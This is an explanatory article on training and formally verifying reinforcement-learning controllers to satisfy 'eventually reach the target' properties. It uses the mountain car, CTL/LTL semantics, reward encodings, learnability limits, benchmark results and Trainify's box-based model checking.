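# Training controllers to provably reach a target: eventual-attainment properties in reinforcement learning

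## What does it mean to require that a controller eventually reaches its target?

A controller is a rule that maps the current state of a machine to its next action, such as how hard to accelerate or which way to turn a joint. Reinforcement learning produces this rule by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts the rule to increase the total reward. The finished rule is now usually a neural network, and a network that scores well in trials may still fail from a starting position that no trial covered. Formal verification grew out of proving programs correct. An engineer writes a requirement in logic, then uses a proof or an exhaustive search to establish that no behaviour of the system violates it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to combine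 the two. It gives as motives that reward functions don't guarantee behaviour and are a clumsy way to describe tasks that extend over time.

One of the simplest requirements of this kind is that the system eventually reaches a target, wherever it starts. Defining this precisely takes some care.

### The car in the valley

The standard toy problem is the mountain car, which Andrew Moore introduced in his doctoral thesis of 1990. A car stands in a valley between two hills and has to get to the top of the right-hand one. Its state is a pair of numbers, the position p (between −1.2 and 0.6) and the velocity v (between −0.07 and 0.07). Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, the documentation page of a public simulator, gives the update for each time step. The action a is −1 for accelerating left, 0 for coasting and 1 for accelerating right:

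v_next = v + 0.001·a − 0.0025·cos(3p)

p_next = p + v_next

The simulator clips both numbers to their ranges, and a car that hits either end wall loses all its velocity. The car starts every run at rest, at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4, near the valley floor, which is at about p = −0.52.

The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill. At p = 0, the slope reduces the velocity by 0.0025 per step, and the engine can add only 0.001. The car must therefore first back up the left slope to gather momentum. If it starts at p = −0.5 and the controller does the obvious thing and always accelerates to the right, the car climbs to about p = −0.27, rolls back, and repeats this forever. It never reaches the target, but no crash or other event marks the failure.

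The details vary between versions. The hilltop is at p = 0.5 in the version above. In Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, where the action is any number between −1 and 1 and the engine is 1.5 times as strong, it is at p = 0.45. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues), which alternates training with formal checking, also puts the hilltop at 0.45, and from here on "the hilltop" means that point. The position update printed in the paper, p_next = p + v, uses the old velocity, whereas the simulator uses the new one. With the engine off, small swings about the valley floor keep their size under the simulator's equations, but under the printed equations they grow by nearly a third with each full swing back and forth. A proof that the car gets out of the valley is therefore a proof about one particular set of equations.

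With a controller in the equations, the current state determines the action, so the action is no longer a free choice. The state and action together determine the next state. The controller and environment form the closed-loop system, and reaching the hilltop is a property of this system, not of the neural network alone.

In training, the car receives a reward of −1 at every step until it arrives. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, so a car that needs 120 steps ends with a return of about −120, and a higher return means a faster climb. Many algorithms weight later rewards less. They multiply the reward that comes t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1:

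return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The value of a state under a given controller is the expected discounted return from that state, and the value function maps each state to its value.

During training, the program sets the car at a starting position, lets the network choose actions, and records each state, action, reward and next state. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from what it should have been, as estimated from these records, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. As Jin and colleagues describe it, the loop ends when it reaches an iteration limit or when the cumulative reward passes a preset threshold. Both stopping rules concern only the sampled runs, so a requirement that covers all of the infinitely many starting positions between −0.6 and −0.4 has to be stated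 in different terms.

### Runs, and formulas about runs

That vocabulary begins with a Kripke structure, which models a system as states joined by arrows called transitions. In the usual definition, given in *Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2026), some states are initial, and every state has at least one outgoing transition. A labelling lists the basic facts that hold in each state, such as "p > 0.45".

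Every state must have an outgoing transition, so every run can continue forever. A run (or path) is an infinite sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows the transitions. For systems that do stop, a common convention is to repeat the final state forever. For example, the mountain car simulator stops when the car reaches the top, so we can treat the car as parked there from then on.

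The closed-loop car is a Kripke structure with infinitely many states, the pairs (p, v). Each state has only one successor, because the controller picks a single action and the equations then determine the next state. Each starting state therefore has exactly one run, so requiring something of all runs means requiring it from all starting states. Runs can branch when something outside the controller varies, such as wind or a slippery track. They can also branch when an analyst groups many states into one to make the structure finite, since different states in the same group may lead to different groups.

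Computation tree logic, or CTL, is a language for requirements on such structures. Its formulas pair a quantifier over runs (A for "on all runs", E for "on some run") with an operator about time. Jin and colleagues use ACTL, the part of CTL that has only the A quantifier and allows "not" only in front of basic facts. Three formulas do most of the work:

- AG(safe): on every run, every state is safe. G stands for "globally".
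- AF(target): on every run, some state is in the target. F stands for "finally".
- A(safe U target): on every run the target is reached at some point, and every state before that point is safe. U stands for "until".

The operator F ("finally") is a special case of U ("until"), because "finally target" means the same as "true until target". AF(target) is therefore a reach-and-avoid requirement with no states to avoid.

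For the car, the requirement is AF(p > 0.45), which means that from every initial state, the car's position eventually exceeds 0.45. The formula sets no deadline, so a car that rocks back and forth ten thousand times before it clears the hill still satisfies it. It also doesn't restrict the car's speed on arrival or anything that happens afterwards. If there is even one initial state from which the car never arrives, the formula is false, however rare that state may be.

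### Safety and liveness

AG and AF are examples of safety and liveness properties respectively, which computer scientists have distinguished for half a century. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, used these names for properties of programs whose parts run at the same time and share data. A safety property states that "something will not happen". In one of his examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer and a consumer takes them out, and the safety property is that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer. A liveness property states that "something must happen", for example that a program will terminate if its input is correct. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls that he took both names from Petri nets, an older diagram notation for concurrent systems, and that the definitions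 were at first informal.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied the exact version of liveness. They treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, namely the runs that satisfy it. The two definitions then turn on what a finite beginning of a run can settle:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. The bad thing has happened by a definite step, and it is beyond repair.
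- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that puts the whole run in P. Nothing that has happened so far can rule out success.

In the car example, if p must stay above −1.1, any violation happens at a specific step, and an observer can stop watching there. If the car must eventually get past 0.45, no finite record of it in the valley is a violation, because it might still reach the top.

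That "might" covers any continuation allowed by the definition, which includes sequences of states that no car could drive. The driver who holds the accelerator to the right will never arrive, and this can be worked out from the equations. The property is still a liveness property because the classification depends only on the requirement, not on the system. Showing that a given car fails it takes reasoning about the dynamics as well as a recording of the car.

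Many useful requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and their first example is "until". A(safe U target) combines the safety property "no unsafe state comes before the target" with the liveness property "the target comes eventually". Jin and colleagues check a formula without the liveness requirement for B2, a small benchmark system with two state variables. Under their formula, the state must either remain safe until it reaches the target or remain safe forever. They correctly list this formula under safety, and a system can satisfy it by staying in the safe region without ever reaching the target.

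Engineers often use different names for these requirements. Jin and colleagues distinguish safety requirements, which keep important quantities within set ranges, from functional requirements, which usually state the objective of the task. The name "functional" fits because a controller can be safe without doing its job. A car parked on the valley floor with its engine off breaks no speed limit and hits no wall, so it satisfies AG(safe), but it violates AF(target) because it never reaches the target.

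The two vocabularies do not match perfectly, though, because the logician's definition of "safety" does not refer to danger. For the mountain car, Jin and colleagues set the safety property that whenever the position is within 0.05 of 0.2, the velocity exceeds 0.02. Going slowly there would hurt nobody, but the property counts as safety because any violation occurs at a definite step. The parked car satisfies it too, since it never comes near 0.2. Lives can also depend on a liveness property, such as the requirement that an aircraft eventually land.

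### Near relatives of "eventually"

"The controller reaches the target" can mean at least six different things, and papers do not all prove the same one. The table lists each meaning and what it leaves unspecified. We use q for probability because p already denotes position.

| Requirement | Formula | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | AF(target) | Any delay, any route, and leaving the target again |
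| Reach within N steps | AF(target), with F limited to N steps | Any route, and leaving again, but no arrival after step N |
| Reach and stay | AF AG(target) | Any delay and route, and earlier visits that do not last |
| Reach-avoid | A(safe U target) | Any delay, and unsafe states after arrival |
| Some run reaches | EF(target) | Any number of runs that never arrive, as long as one does |
| Reach with probability at least q | P≥q(F target) | Runs that never arrive, with total probability up to 1 − q |

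The version with a deadline is stronger than AF. It is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because once N steps have passed without arrival, no continuation can satisfy it. The discrete simulator cuts every run off at 200 steps. A car still in the valley at that point has violated the 200-step requirement, but we can't tell from the run whether AF holds. In a finite Kripke structure, AF does imply a deadline. A run that avoids the target for more steps than there are states must visit some state twice, and the system could then repeat that loop forever. So if AF(target) holds in a structure with n states, every run arrives in fewer than n steps. Infinite structures have no such general bound.

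Reach-and-stay is the natural requirement for stabilisation tasks, such as swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there. Katoen (2011), in *PCTL Expressiveness*, a lecture on logics for probabilistic systems, notes that CTL has no formula for "every run is, from some point on, always in the target". The CTL formula AF AG(target) is stricter, because it requires every run to reach a point after which leaving the target is impossible. Consider a system that starts in the target and at each step may either stay or leave. If it leaves, it returns at the next step and then stays for good. Every run ends up permanently in the target, but AF AG(target) is false because the run that never leaves could still do so at any step. For the deterministic car, which has only one run from each starting state, the two conditions are equivalent.

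EF(target) is the weakest of the six on most systems. It shows that arrival is possible, which is useful to know about a model, but a controller satisfies it even if it arrives only when every gust of wind helps. ACTL excludes EF(target) because it has no E quantifier. When each starting state has a single run, EF(target) is also equivalent to AF(target). For the deterministic car, the remaining distinctions are whether it arrives, by when, through which states, and whether it stays.

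### A coin that never shows heads

The last row of the table introduces probability. If you toss a fair coin forever, heads eventually appears with probability 1, because the chance of seeing no heads tends to zero as the number of tosses grows. That chance is 1 in 1,024 for ten tosses and less than one in a million for twenty.

AF(heads) is nevertheless false, because A covers every run, regardless of its probability. As a Kripke structure, the coin has two states, heads and tails, with arrows from each to both. The run that stays in tails forever follows an arrow at every step, so it is a run of the structure, and it never reaches heads.

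Katoen gives the same argument in general form for Markov chains, which are Kripke structures with a probability on each arrow. If AF(target) holds, the system reaches the target with probability 1. The converse fails because runs that avoid the target forever may exist and together have probability zero, since the probability of avoiding it can shrink to zero over infinitely many steps. AG(safe), however, holds exactly when the system stays safe with probability 1. A run that reaches an unsafe state does so after finitely many steps, and the probability of those steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. For the same reason, EF(target) holds exactly when the probability of reaching the target is above zero.

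For finite chains, the logic can be modified to disregard freak runs. Katoen's lecture uses a fairness condition, which requires any run that visits a state infinitely often to also visit each of that state's direct successors infinitely often. The all-tails run is unfair because it visits tails infinitely often but never visits heads. If A ranges only over fair runs, AF(target) and "reached with probability 1" agree on every finite chain. An equivalent condition for finite chains, which doesn't use fairness, is that on every run the target remains reachable at least until the run reaches it. The coin satisfies this condition because heads is always one step away.

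In an infinite Markov chain, whether the target is reached with probability 1 can depend on the transition probabilities, not only on which transitions are possible. Katoen's example is essentially a walker on an endless row of positions who, at each step, moves away from home with some fixed probability and towards home otherwise. The walker gets home with probability 1 if the probability of moving away is at most one half, but has a positive probability of never getting home if it is three quarters. The possible transitions are the same in both cases. Whether a CTL formula holds doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so no CTL formula can be equivalent to "home with probability 1".

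Which reading suits a system depends on where its uncertainty comes from. AF suits a deterministic closed loop such as the mountain car, and it is stricter than a probabilistic requirement even though the simulator draws the starting position at random. The starting positions span an interval of width 0.2. A controller that reaches the hilltop with probability 0.99 over that draw may fail on starting positions with a combined width of 0.002, and it will fail from them every time. AF also suits a system under disturbances of unknown origin but limited size, if every permitted sequence of disturbances counts as a separate run. The controller must then reach the target even under the worst sequence.

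AF is often too strong a requirement for a system with truly random disturbances, for the same reason as in the coin example. If each gust of wind can push the car back far enough, some endless sequence of gusts keeps it in the valley, so AF(p > 0.45) is false for every controller. The closest attainable requirement is that the car reaches the target with probability 1. If even that is impossible, for example because a gust can tip the car into a ditch from which it cannot return, one can still try to prove a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target.

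## Can the property simply be turned into a reward?

Reinforcement learning maximises total reward, so the obvious way to train a controller to reach its target is to choose a reward whose total is highest when it does. The mountain car's usual reward of −1 per step seems to do this, since a car that never arrives gets the lowest possible return.

Training maximises the average return, so it can favour a controller that fails from some starting positions. Suppose one controller gets the car up the hill in 100 steps from 99% of the starting positions and never gets it up from the other 1%. With the simulator's 200-step limit, its average return is −(0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 200) = −101. A second controller needs 120 steps from every position, so it averages −120. Training favours the first controller, although only the second satisfies AF(p > 0.45).

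A heavier penalty for failure can reverse this ranking, but only if the failing positions have a nonzero probability. Here the penalty for a failed run would have to exceed 2,100. If the failing positions made up 0.1% of the starts, it would have to exceed 20,100. A single failing position has probability zero, so no penalty on it changes the average, even though it still makes AF false.

### What discounting does to slow controllers

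Discounting introduces a different error, which would remain even if training could average over every run exactly. If the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.99, a run that arrives after t steps returns 0.99^t. Suppose one controller arrives after 200 steps in every run, while another arrives after 10 steps in 60% of runs and drives into a ditch in the rest.

- Slow but certain: 0.99^200 ≈ 0.134
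- Fast but unreliable: 0.6 × 0.99^10 ≈ 0.543

The unreliable controller scores four times as much. Going back to a penalty of 1 per step doesn't help, because with discounting and no time limit, a run of t steps returns −100 + 100 × 0.99^t, which still ranks the unreliable controller higher.

*Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) shows the effect in a small grid world. A robot has to visit cell A and then cell B, but many of the cells are traps and one move in five slips sideways. The best controller completes the task with probability 0.780, but its discounted value at γ = 0.95 is only 0.017. A worse controller succeeds with probability 0.675 and has a discounted value of 0.404.

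In the ditch example, raising γ above about 0.9973 restores the right order. If the certain controller needed 2,000 steps instead of 200, γ would have to exceed about 0.9997. Every finite environment has some γ below 1 that is high enough, but its value depends on the transition probabilities, which reinforcement learning normally assumes are not known in advance.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that no discounted reward avoids this problem, even if the reward depends on the whole history of the run. In their four-state environment, for any reward and discount factor the designer fixes, there are transition probabilities under which one controller earns the highest return even though another is more likely to reach the target.

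The proof relies on a jump in the probability of reaching the target. One action leads to a waiting state, and another leads straight to the target. If the system can never leave the waiting state, the reward must give waiting a lower return than the direct action. If the system instead has a tiny probability of moving from the waiting state to the target at each step, waiting reaches the target with probability 1, but so late that discounting removes nearly all the benefit and the return barely changes. When the direct action is then made to fail very occasionally, it becomes less likely than waiting to reach the target but still earns the higher return.

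This problem does not arise in a deterministic system. A run that reaches the target has a positive discounted return, however late it arrives, and a run that never reaches it has a return of zero. A controller that is optimal from every state therefore reaches the target from every state where that is possible. For the mountain car, discounting is thus a smaller obstacle than training, which yields a network that is only roughly optimal, and only on average.

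### Making the return equal the probability

If the task has a deadline, an exact repair exists. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, consider a system with random disturbances that must reach a target set within a fixed time and before it enters an avoid set. The probability of success is not naturally a sum of rewards, because success depends on the whole sequence of states. Three changes make it one:

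1. Add the remaining time to the state.
2. Make the target set and the avoid set absorbing, so that a run that enters either one stays there.
3. Pay 1 at the final step if the state is then in the target set, and nothing at any other time.

A run is in the target at the final step if and only if it reached the target in time without first entering the avoid set. A run earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the expected undiscounted return is the reach-avoid probability.

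The state must include the remaining time because the best action can depend on it. With 200 steps left, the slow controller from the ditch example succeeds with probability 1 and the fast one with probability 0.6. With 100 steps left, the slow one cannot succeed, so the fast one is the better choice. The drawback of this encoding is that it expresses "reach the target within N steps" rather than AF(target), and the designer has to pick N.

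A reward that comes at most once per run also makes learning hard. Hoshino and Nakahira tried to train a simulated car to hold a controlled drift, a task with eight state variables, using TD3, a standard algorithm. Training from a wide range of starting states did not work well because most runs ended without reaching the target and so carried little information. They had to start training near the target and then widen the range.

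### Formulas that need a memory

In Xuan and Wang's grid, the robot's position doesn't show whether it has already visited A, so no reward based on position alone can express "A, then B". Researchers usually write such tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the operators F (eventually), G (always) and U (until). LTL has no quantifier over runs, so a formula is true or false of a single run, and the aim is to maximise the probability that a run satisfies it.

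Alur and colleagues describe the standard method. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that changes state according to the basic facts that hold at each step. The automaton runs alongside the environment, so the combined state records both where the system is and how much of the task is done. The designer attaches rewards to the combined system so that a high return goes with satisfying the formula, and an ordinary learning algorithm then trains a controller to maximize that return. The grid has 20 cells and the automaton has three states (nothing done, A visited, both visited in order), which makes 60 combined states. For AF(target), two automaton states are enough.

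Some tasks never finish, such as "visit A again and again". For these, the automaton accepts a run if it passes through certain accepting states infinitely often. Such properties are called omega-regular. Logically constrained reinforcement learning, by Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, and the omega-regular method of Hahn and colleagues both reward accepting behaviour using an adjustable parameter. The learned controller becomes optimal for the property as the parameter approaches a limit. Alur and colleagues point out that the correctness proofs for some schemes of this type show that a good enough parameter value exists, but not how to compute it.

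Eventual discounting, by Voloshin, Verma and Yue, applies the discount factor γ only when the run visits an accepting state, so taking longer to get there doesn't reduce the return. In the ditch example, with an absorbing target, every run that reaches the target returns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, whether it took 10 steps or 200. The certain controller scores 100 and the unreliable one 60.

Another option is to give a reward of 1 for every step after arrival and use the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. A run's average is 1 if it reaches the target and 0 otherwise, so the expected average is the probability of reaching the target. Alur and colleagues prove that this approach preserves the best controller for reachability and safety, but that it does not extend to "infinitely often" if the reward rule must be the same for all environments.

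### Why samples alone cannot settle "eventually"

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that, even with a correct encoding of "eventually", no algorithm can guarantee a controller nearly as good as the best one after any finite number of trials.

They use the standard definition of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a controller whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The algorithm may sample transitions but doesn't know their probabilities in advance. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the guarantee must hold in every finite environment.

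Yang and colleagues show that, under these conditions, a formula is learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed number H, the first H states of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. The liveness property "eventually" and the safety property "always safe" are both non-finitary, so the distinction between safety and liveness does not determine which formulas are learnable.

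Two small environments show where the difficulty comes from. Each has a start, a goal and a trap, and two actions, a and b. In the first, a moves from the start to the goal with probability q, b moves from the start to the trap with probability q, and both otherwise stay put. In the second, a and b are swapped. However small q is, repeating the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, and repeating the wrong one leads to the trap with probability 1.

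Until the samples include at least one exit from the start, both environments produce the same data. Any rule for choosing a controller from that data must then fail at least half the time in one of them. The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − q)^N, so the algorithm needs

½(1 − q)^N ≤ δ, which means N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − q).

For δ = 0.1, that is 16 samples if q = 0.1, about 1,600 if q = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if q is one in a million. For any N the algorithm uses, N samples are too few if q is small enough.

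A deadline removes the problem by limiting how much a wrong guess can reduce the probability of success. Suppose q is one in a million. Without a deadline, a wrong guess turns certain success into certain failure. With a deadline of 200 steps, even the right action succeeds with a probability of at most 0.0002, so a wrong guess lowers the probability of success by no more than that.

Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on this pair of environments, with q between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of learning a near-optimal controller rose steeply as q fell.

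The theorem applies to learning from samples in an unknown random environment. It doesn't rule out a proof when an engineer has the mountain car's equations, and formal verification always starts from some model.

### What extra knowledge buys

Most responses to the theorem drop one of its assumptions. For example, an algorithm by Ashok and colleagues does not let the user choose ε. It returns a controller and the smallest ε it can justify in the time available, which may be 1, and an ε of 1 guarantees nothing.

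Other methods ask for a fact about the environment. If the user knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, about 1,600 samples meet the bound in the example above. An alternative is the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps to the target on those runs that reach it. Suppose some optimal controller has an expected conditional distance of at most L. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026), which also allows for an opponent who makes some of the moves, shows that cutting runs off at

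H = 2(L + 1)/ε

steps changes that controller's probability of reaching the target by at most ε/2. The reason is simple: if successful runs take L steps on average, at most a fraction L/H of them can take longer than H. The algorithm can then solve the problem with deadline H, which is learnable, and allow itself the other ε/2 as learning error. For L = 200 and ε = 0.05, the deadline is 8,040 steps. Of course, the guarantee is only as good as the value of L that the user supplies.

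*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that guesses the smallest transition probability instead of requiring it as an input. At stage k, the algorithm assumes that this probability is 1/2^k, and it also sets ε and δ to 1/2^k. The guess eventually falls below the true value, and from then on the PAC guarantee applies. Later, ε also falls below the gap between the best controller and the next best, so any controller within ε of optimal is optimal. The stages' failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage every controller the algorithm returns is optimal.

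But the user cannot tell when the algorithm has reached that stage. The paper's general lower bound on the gap is also extremely small. For ten states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, it guarantees optimality only from about stage 193. In practice, the learned controllers' success probability settled much earlier, at a median of stage 2 across nine standard benchmarks. On one of these, the dining philosophers problem, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on that probability only began to converge around stage 16, so the algorithm found a good controller long before it could show that the controller was good.

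Xuan and Wang give up the finite-sample guarantee and aim for the exact optimum. Their method covers co-safe formulas, which are those that a finite beginning of a run can prove true, and "eventually" is one of them. They begin with a reason why simply setting γ = 1 can fail. Many algorithms learn values from the rule that the value of an action equals the expected value of the best action afterwards. Suppose a state offers a choice between waiting, which changes nothing, and trying, which reaches the target half the time and otherwise fails for good. The value of trying is 0.5. Waiting leads back to the same choice, so the rule only requires

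value(wait) = max(value(wait), 0.5),

and every number from 0.5 upwards satisfies it. If the estimate for waiting happens to settle at 0.9, the controller waits forever.

To fix this, Xuan and Wang use discounting only to identify the states from which a given controller can never reach the target. Whatever γ is, these are exactly the states whose discounted value under that controller is zero. They estimate the discounted values, fix the value of these states at zero, and then estimate the undiscounted probabilities for the rest, which are now uniquely determined. The controller switches to another action only if that action is strictly better. They prove that, with probability 1, the procedure stops at an optimal controller after finitely many improvements. The proof assumes that every relevant state is visited an unlimited number of times, that the cut-off for treating a value as zero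 is below the smallest positive value, and that the action values are exact. On the misleading grid, the sample-based method reached the optimal 0.780 after seven improvements.

All of these results are for finite environments, mostly small ones, and none of them covers a neural network that steers a continuous system.

### How often trained controllers satisfy their formulas

For larger tasks the evidence is experimental. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) compared five methods that train a single controller to follow many LTL formulas. The tasks include a grid of letters, a robot that moves among coloured zones, and a seven-jointed arm. A typical formula requires the robot to avoid green until it reaches blue or magenta, and then avoid green until it reaches yellow. They tested the methods on formulas like those used in training and on unseen ones, which often had longer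 sequences of goals. They trained each method with five random seeds and ran 100 trajectories per seed. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the formula, first for familiar formulas and then for unseen ones.

| Method | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% / 1% | 58% / 4% | 37% / 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% / 66% | 85% / 63% | 90% / 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% / 79% | 92% / 69% | 96% / 75% |
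| DeepLTL | 83% / 70% | 84% / 71% | 98% / 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% / 94% | 98% / 96% | 100% / 100% |

GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a hard constraint instead of as part of the reward, and it performs much better than the other methods on the benchmark. The same group developed both GenZ-LTL and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Many of the failures were timeouts. With DeepLTL on unseen letter formulas, 3% of runs broke an avoidance rule, while 27% ran out of time without satisfying or violating the formula. Some of the runs that timed out might have succeeded later.

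Scores were lower on harder tasks. The three methods tested succeeded in 44%, 51% and 69% of runs when several robots had to reach their regions at the same time. On tasks with no end point, GCRL-LTL broke a safety rule in 18% to 56% of runs, depending on the task, while GenZ-LTL did so in at most 5%.

AF(target) allows no failures, so even a perfect score is weak evidence for it. If a single controller succeeded in all 500 random runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence.

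A correct encoding doesn't close this gap, because it only guarantees that the controller with the highest possible return is the right one. Training stops at some other controller, and the encoding doesn't limit how far that controller falls short. The network's own estimate of its success can't replace a proof either. In the drifting task, where the ideal return is exactly the reach-avoid probability, Hoshino and Nakahira compared the learned estimates with simulated outcomes. Their best version had a mean squared error of 0.0586, or a typical error of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A high return is no more reliable, since Jin and colleagues found controllers on the B2 benchmark that earned more reward and still missed the target.

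## How can a controller be model-checked while it is being trained?

Sampled runs can't show that every run reaches the target, but a model checker can. A model checker is a program that exhaustively searches a Kripke structure to decide whether the structure satisfies a given formula. The structure must have a finite number of states, but the closed-loop car has infinitely many. The structure must also specify where each state leads, which for a trained controller depends on a neural network.

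Trainify (Jin et al., 2022) handles both problems by changing what the network learns. It divides the state space into finitely many boxes and trains a controller that takes a single action throughout each box. After each round of training, it builds a Kripke structure whose states are the boxes and checks the required formulas on it. If a formula fails, Trainify splits the boxes where it failed and trains again. The paper's running example is the mountain car with AF(p > 0.45). The method assumes that the engineer knows the environment's equations and that both the environment and the controller are deterministic.

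### One action per box

A box, or abstract state, is a range for each state variable. One box in the paper holds all states with a position between 0 and 0.2 and a velocity between 0 and 0.02. Covering the car's state space would take 63 boxes of this size.

A conventional network for the car has two inputs, p and v. Trainify's network has four, the lower and upper bounds of the position range and of the velocity range. In general, n state variables need 2n inputs. When the car is at p = 0.19 and v = 0.01, the program looks up the box that contains this state and passes the box's bounds, 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02, to the network. It passes the same four numbers when the car is at p = 0.05 and v = 0.018, so the network must return the same action. The simulator then applies this action to the exact state.

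The rest of training stays the same. Jin and colleagues used two standard algorithms: DQN, which estimates the value of each of a few possible actions, and DDPG, which outputs an action from a continuous range. The reward is the ordinary one and doesn't include the formula, which affects only when training stops and, after a failed check, which boxes are split. Within a round, the network learns to climb the hill quickly, but it isn't trained to satisfy AF itself. Splitting boxes would not make the car arrive if the reward did not already favour arriving.

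Large boxes limit how good the controller can be. A sensible rule for the mountain car is to accelerate in the direction it is already moving. A box with velocities from −0.01 to 0.01 includes states where the car is moving left and states where it is moving right, so any single action is wrong for some of them. Smaller boxes reduce this problem but give the model checker more states to search.

An alternative is to train a conventional network first and look for suitable boxes afterwards. Bacci and Parker did this in 2020, splitting regions until the network took the same action throughout each one. As Jin and colleagues point out, this takes a lot of computation because it requires repeatedly bounding the network's output over whole regions. If the actions are continuous, the network may choose a slightly different action in every state, and then no such regions exist.

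### From boxes to a Kripke structure

Trainify starts from the box that contains the initial states and works outwards:

1. Ask the network for the box's action.
2. For each state variable, find the smallest and largest values it can have one step later, over all states in the box.
3. Draw an arrow to every box that overlaps these ranges.
4. Repeat for each newly reached box until no new ones appear.

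Take the box above, with p between 0 and 0.2 and v between 0 and 0.02, and suppose its action is to accelerate right. The paper's equations give

p_next = p + v, which lies between 0 and 0.22

v_next = v + 0.001 − 0.0025·cos(3p), which lies between −0.0015 and 0.0189.

If the neighbouring boxes have the same size, these ranges overlap four boxes: the original box, its neighbour to the right, and the two boxes directly below them, where the velocity is negative. The Kripke structure therefore has four arrows from the original box, including one back to itself.

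The network's action is a constant in step 2, so a larger network doesn't make the ranges any harder to compute. It only takes slightly longer to query.

The paper prints a different velocity range for this example, from −0.0035 to 0.0165, which is the result if the engine pushes left and cos(3p) stays at 1. This range leaves out real successors, since a car at p = 0.2 with v = 0.02 has a velocity of 0.0189 one step later. The mistake may well be confined to the illustration. But a range that is too narrow can produce a false proof, whereas one that is too wide can only make a proof harder to find. Trainify computes its ranges with SciPy, a general numerical library whose optimisers can settle on a local maximum and miss a higher one, which would make the range too narrow.

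Each box also needs labels for the basic facts that hold in it. If the position ranges are 0.2 wide, the last one runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so it contains states on both sides of 0.45. If Trainify labelled this box as target, a car that coasted up to 0.41 and rolled back would count as having arrived, and the check of AF(p > 0.45) could succeed for a controller that never reaches the hilltop.

*Learning on Abstract Domains*, an earlier paper from the same group (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), gives the right rule, under which a box satisfies a basic fact only if every state in it does. The box from 0.4 to 0.6 is then not a target box. The check can succeed only if the car goes on to a box wholly beyond 0.45, or if the program splits the box at 0.45. Similarly, a partly safe box can't count as safe when the formula is AG(safe).

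The same rule applies to negated facts, so the box from 0.4 to 0.6 satisfies neither "p > 0.45" nor "not p > 0.45". This causes no trouble in ACTL, which allows "not" only in front of basic facts. The model checker can treat a basic fact and its negation as separate labels, without ever inferring one from the absence of the other.

Once the arrows and labels are in place, the check is a standard graph computation. For AF(target), the model checker marks all target boxes, then marks any box whose arrows all lead to marked boxes, and continues until it can mark no more. The formula holds if every initial box ends up marked. Any reachable box that remains unmarked is a counterexample. For AG(safe), the model checker searches for a reachable box that isn't safe.

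### Why a pass carries over to the real system

When the car is in box B, the controller takes B's action. The next state lies within the computed ranges, so it is in one of the boxes to which B has an arrow. The same is true at every later step, so each real run follows a path of arrows through the boxes. If AF(target) holds in the model, every path reaches a target box, including the one the real car follows. All states in a target box are in the target, so the car reaches the target.

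In *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a summary of a talk on this line of work, Zhang calls the box model a simulation of the real system, meaning that every real transition has a matching transition between boxes. The model usually also contains paths that no car can follow, because it records only which box the car is in, not where it is in that box.

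The model's extra paths can make a formula about all runs fail when it holds for the car, so a failed check doesn't by itself show that the controller is bad. They can't make such a formula pass when it is false for the car. A formula about some run, such as EF(target), could pass because of a path that exists only in the model, so Trainify uses ACTL, which has no E quantifier.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reports that most methods for verifying trained controllers analyze an abstraction of the loop between controller and environment. Their guarantees therefore depend on what the abstraction preserves. When the abstraction uses boxes, the key step is to show that every real successor lies in one of the successor boxes, which *Learning on Abstract Domains* proves.

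The soundness theorem in the Trainify paper is about a second abstraction, which helps when there are many state variables. It drops every variable that doesn't occur in the formula and merges all boxes that differ only in those variables. The theorem states that if an ACTL formula holds in the merged model, it also holds in the unmerged one. Jin and colleagues omit the proof as straightforward, and the argument is the same as before, since merging can add paths but can't remove any.

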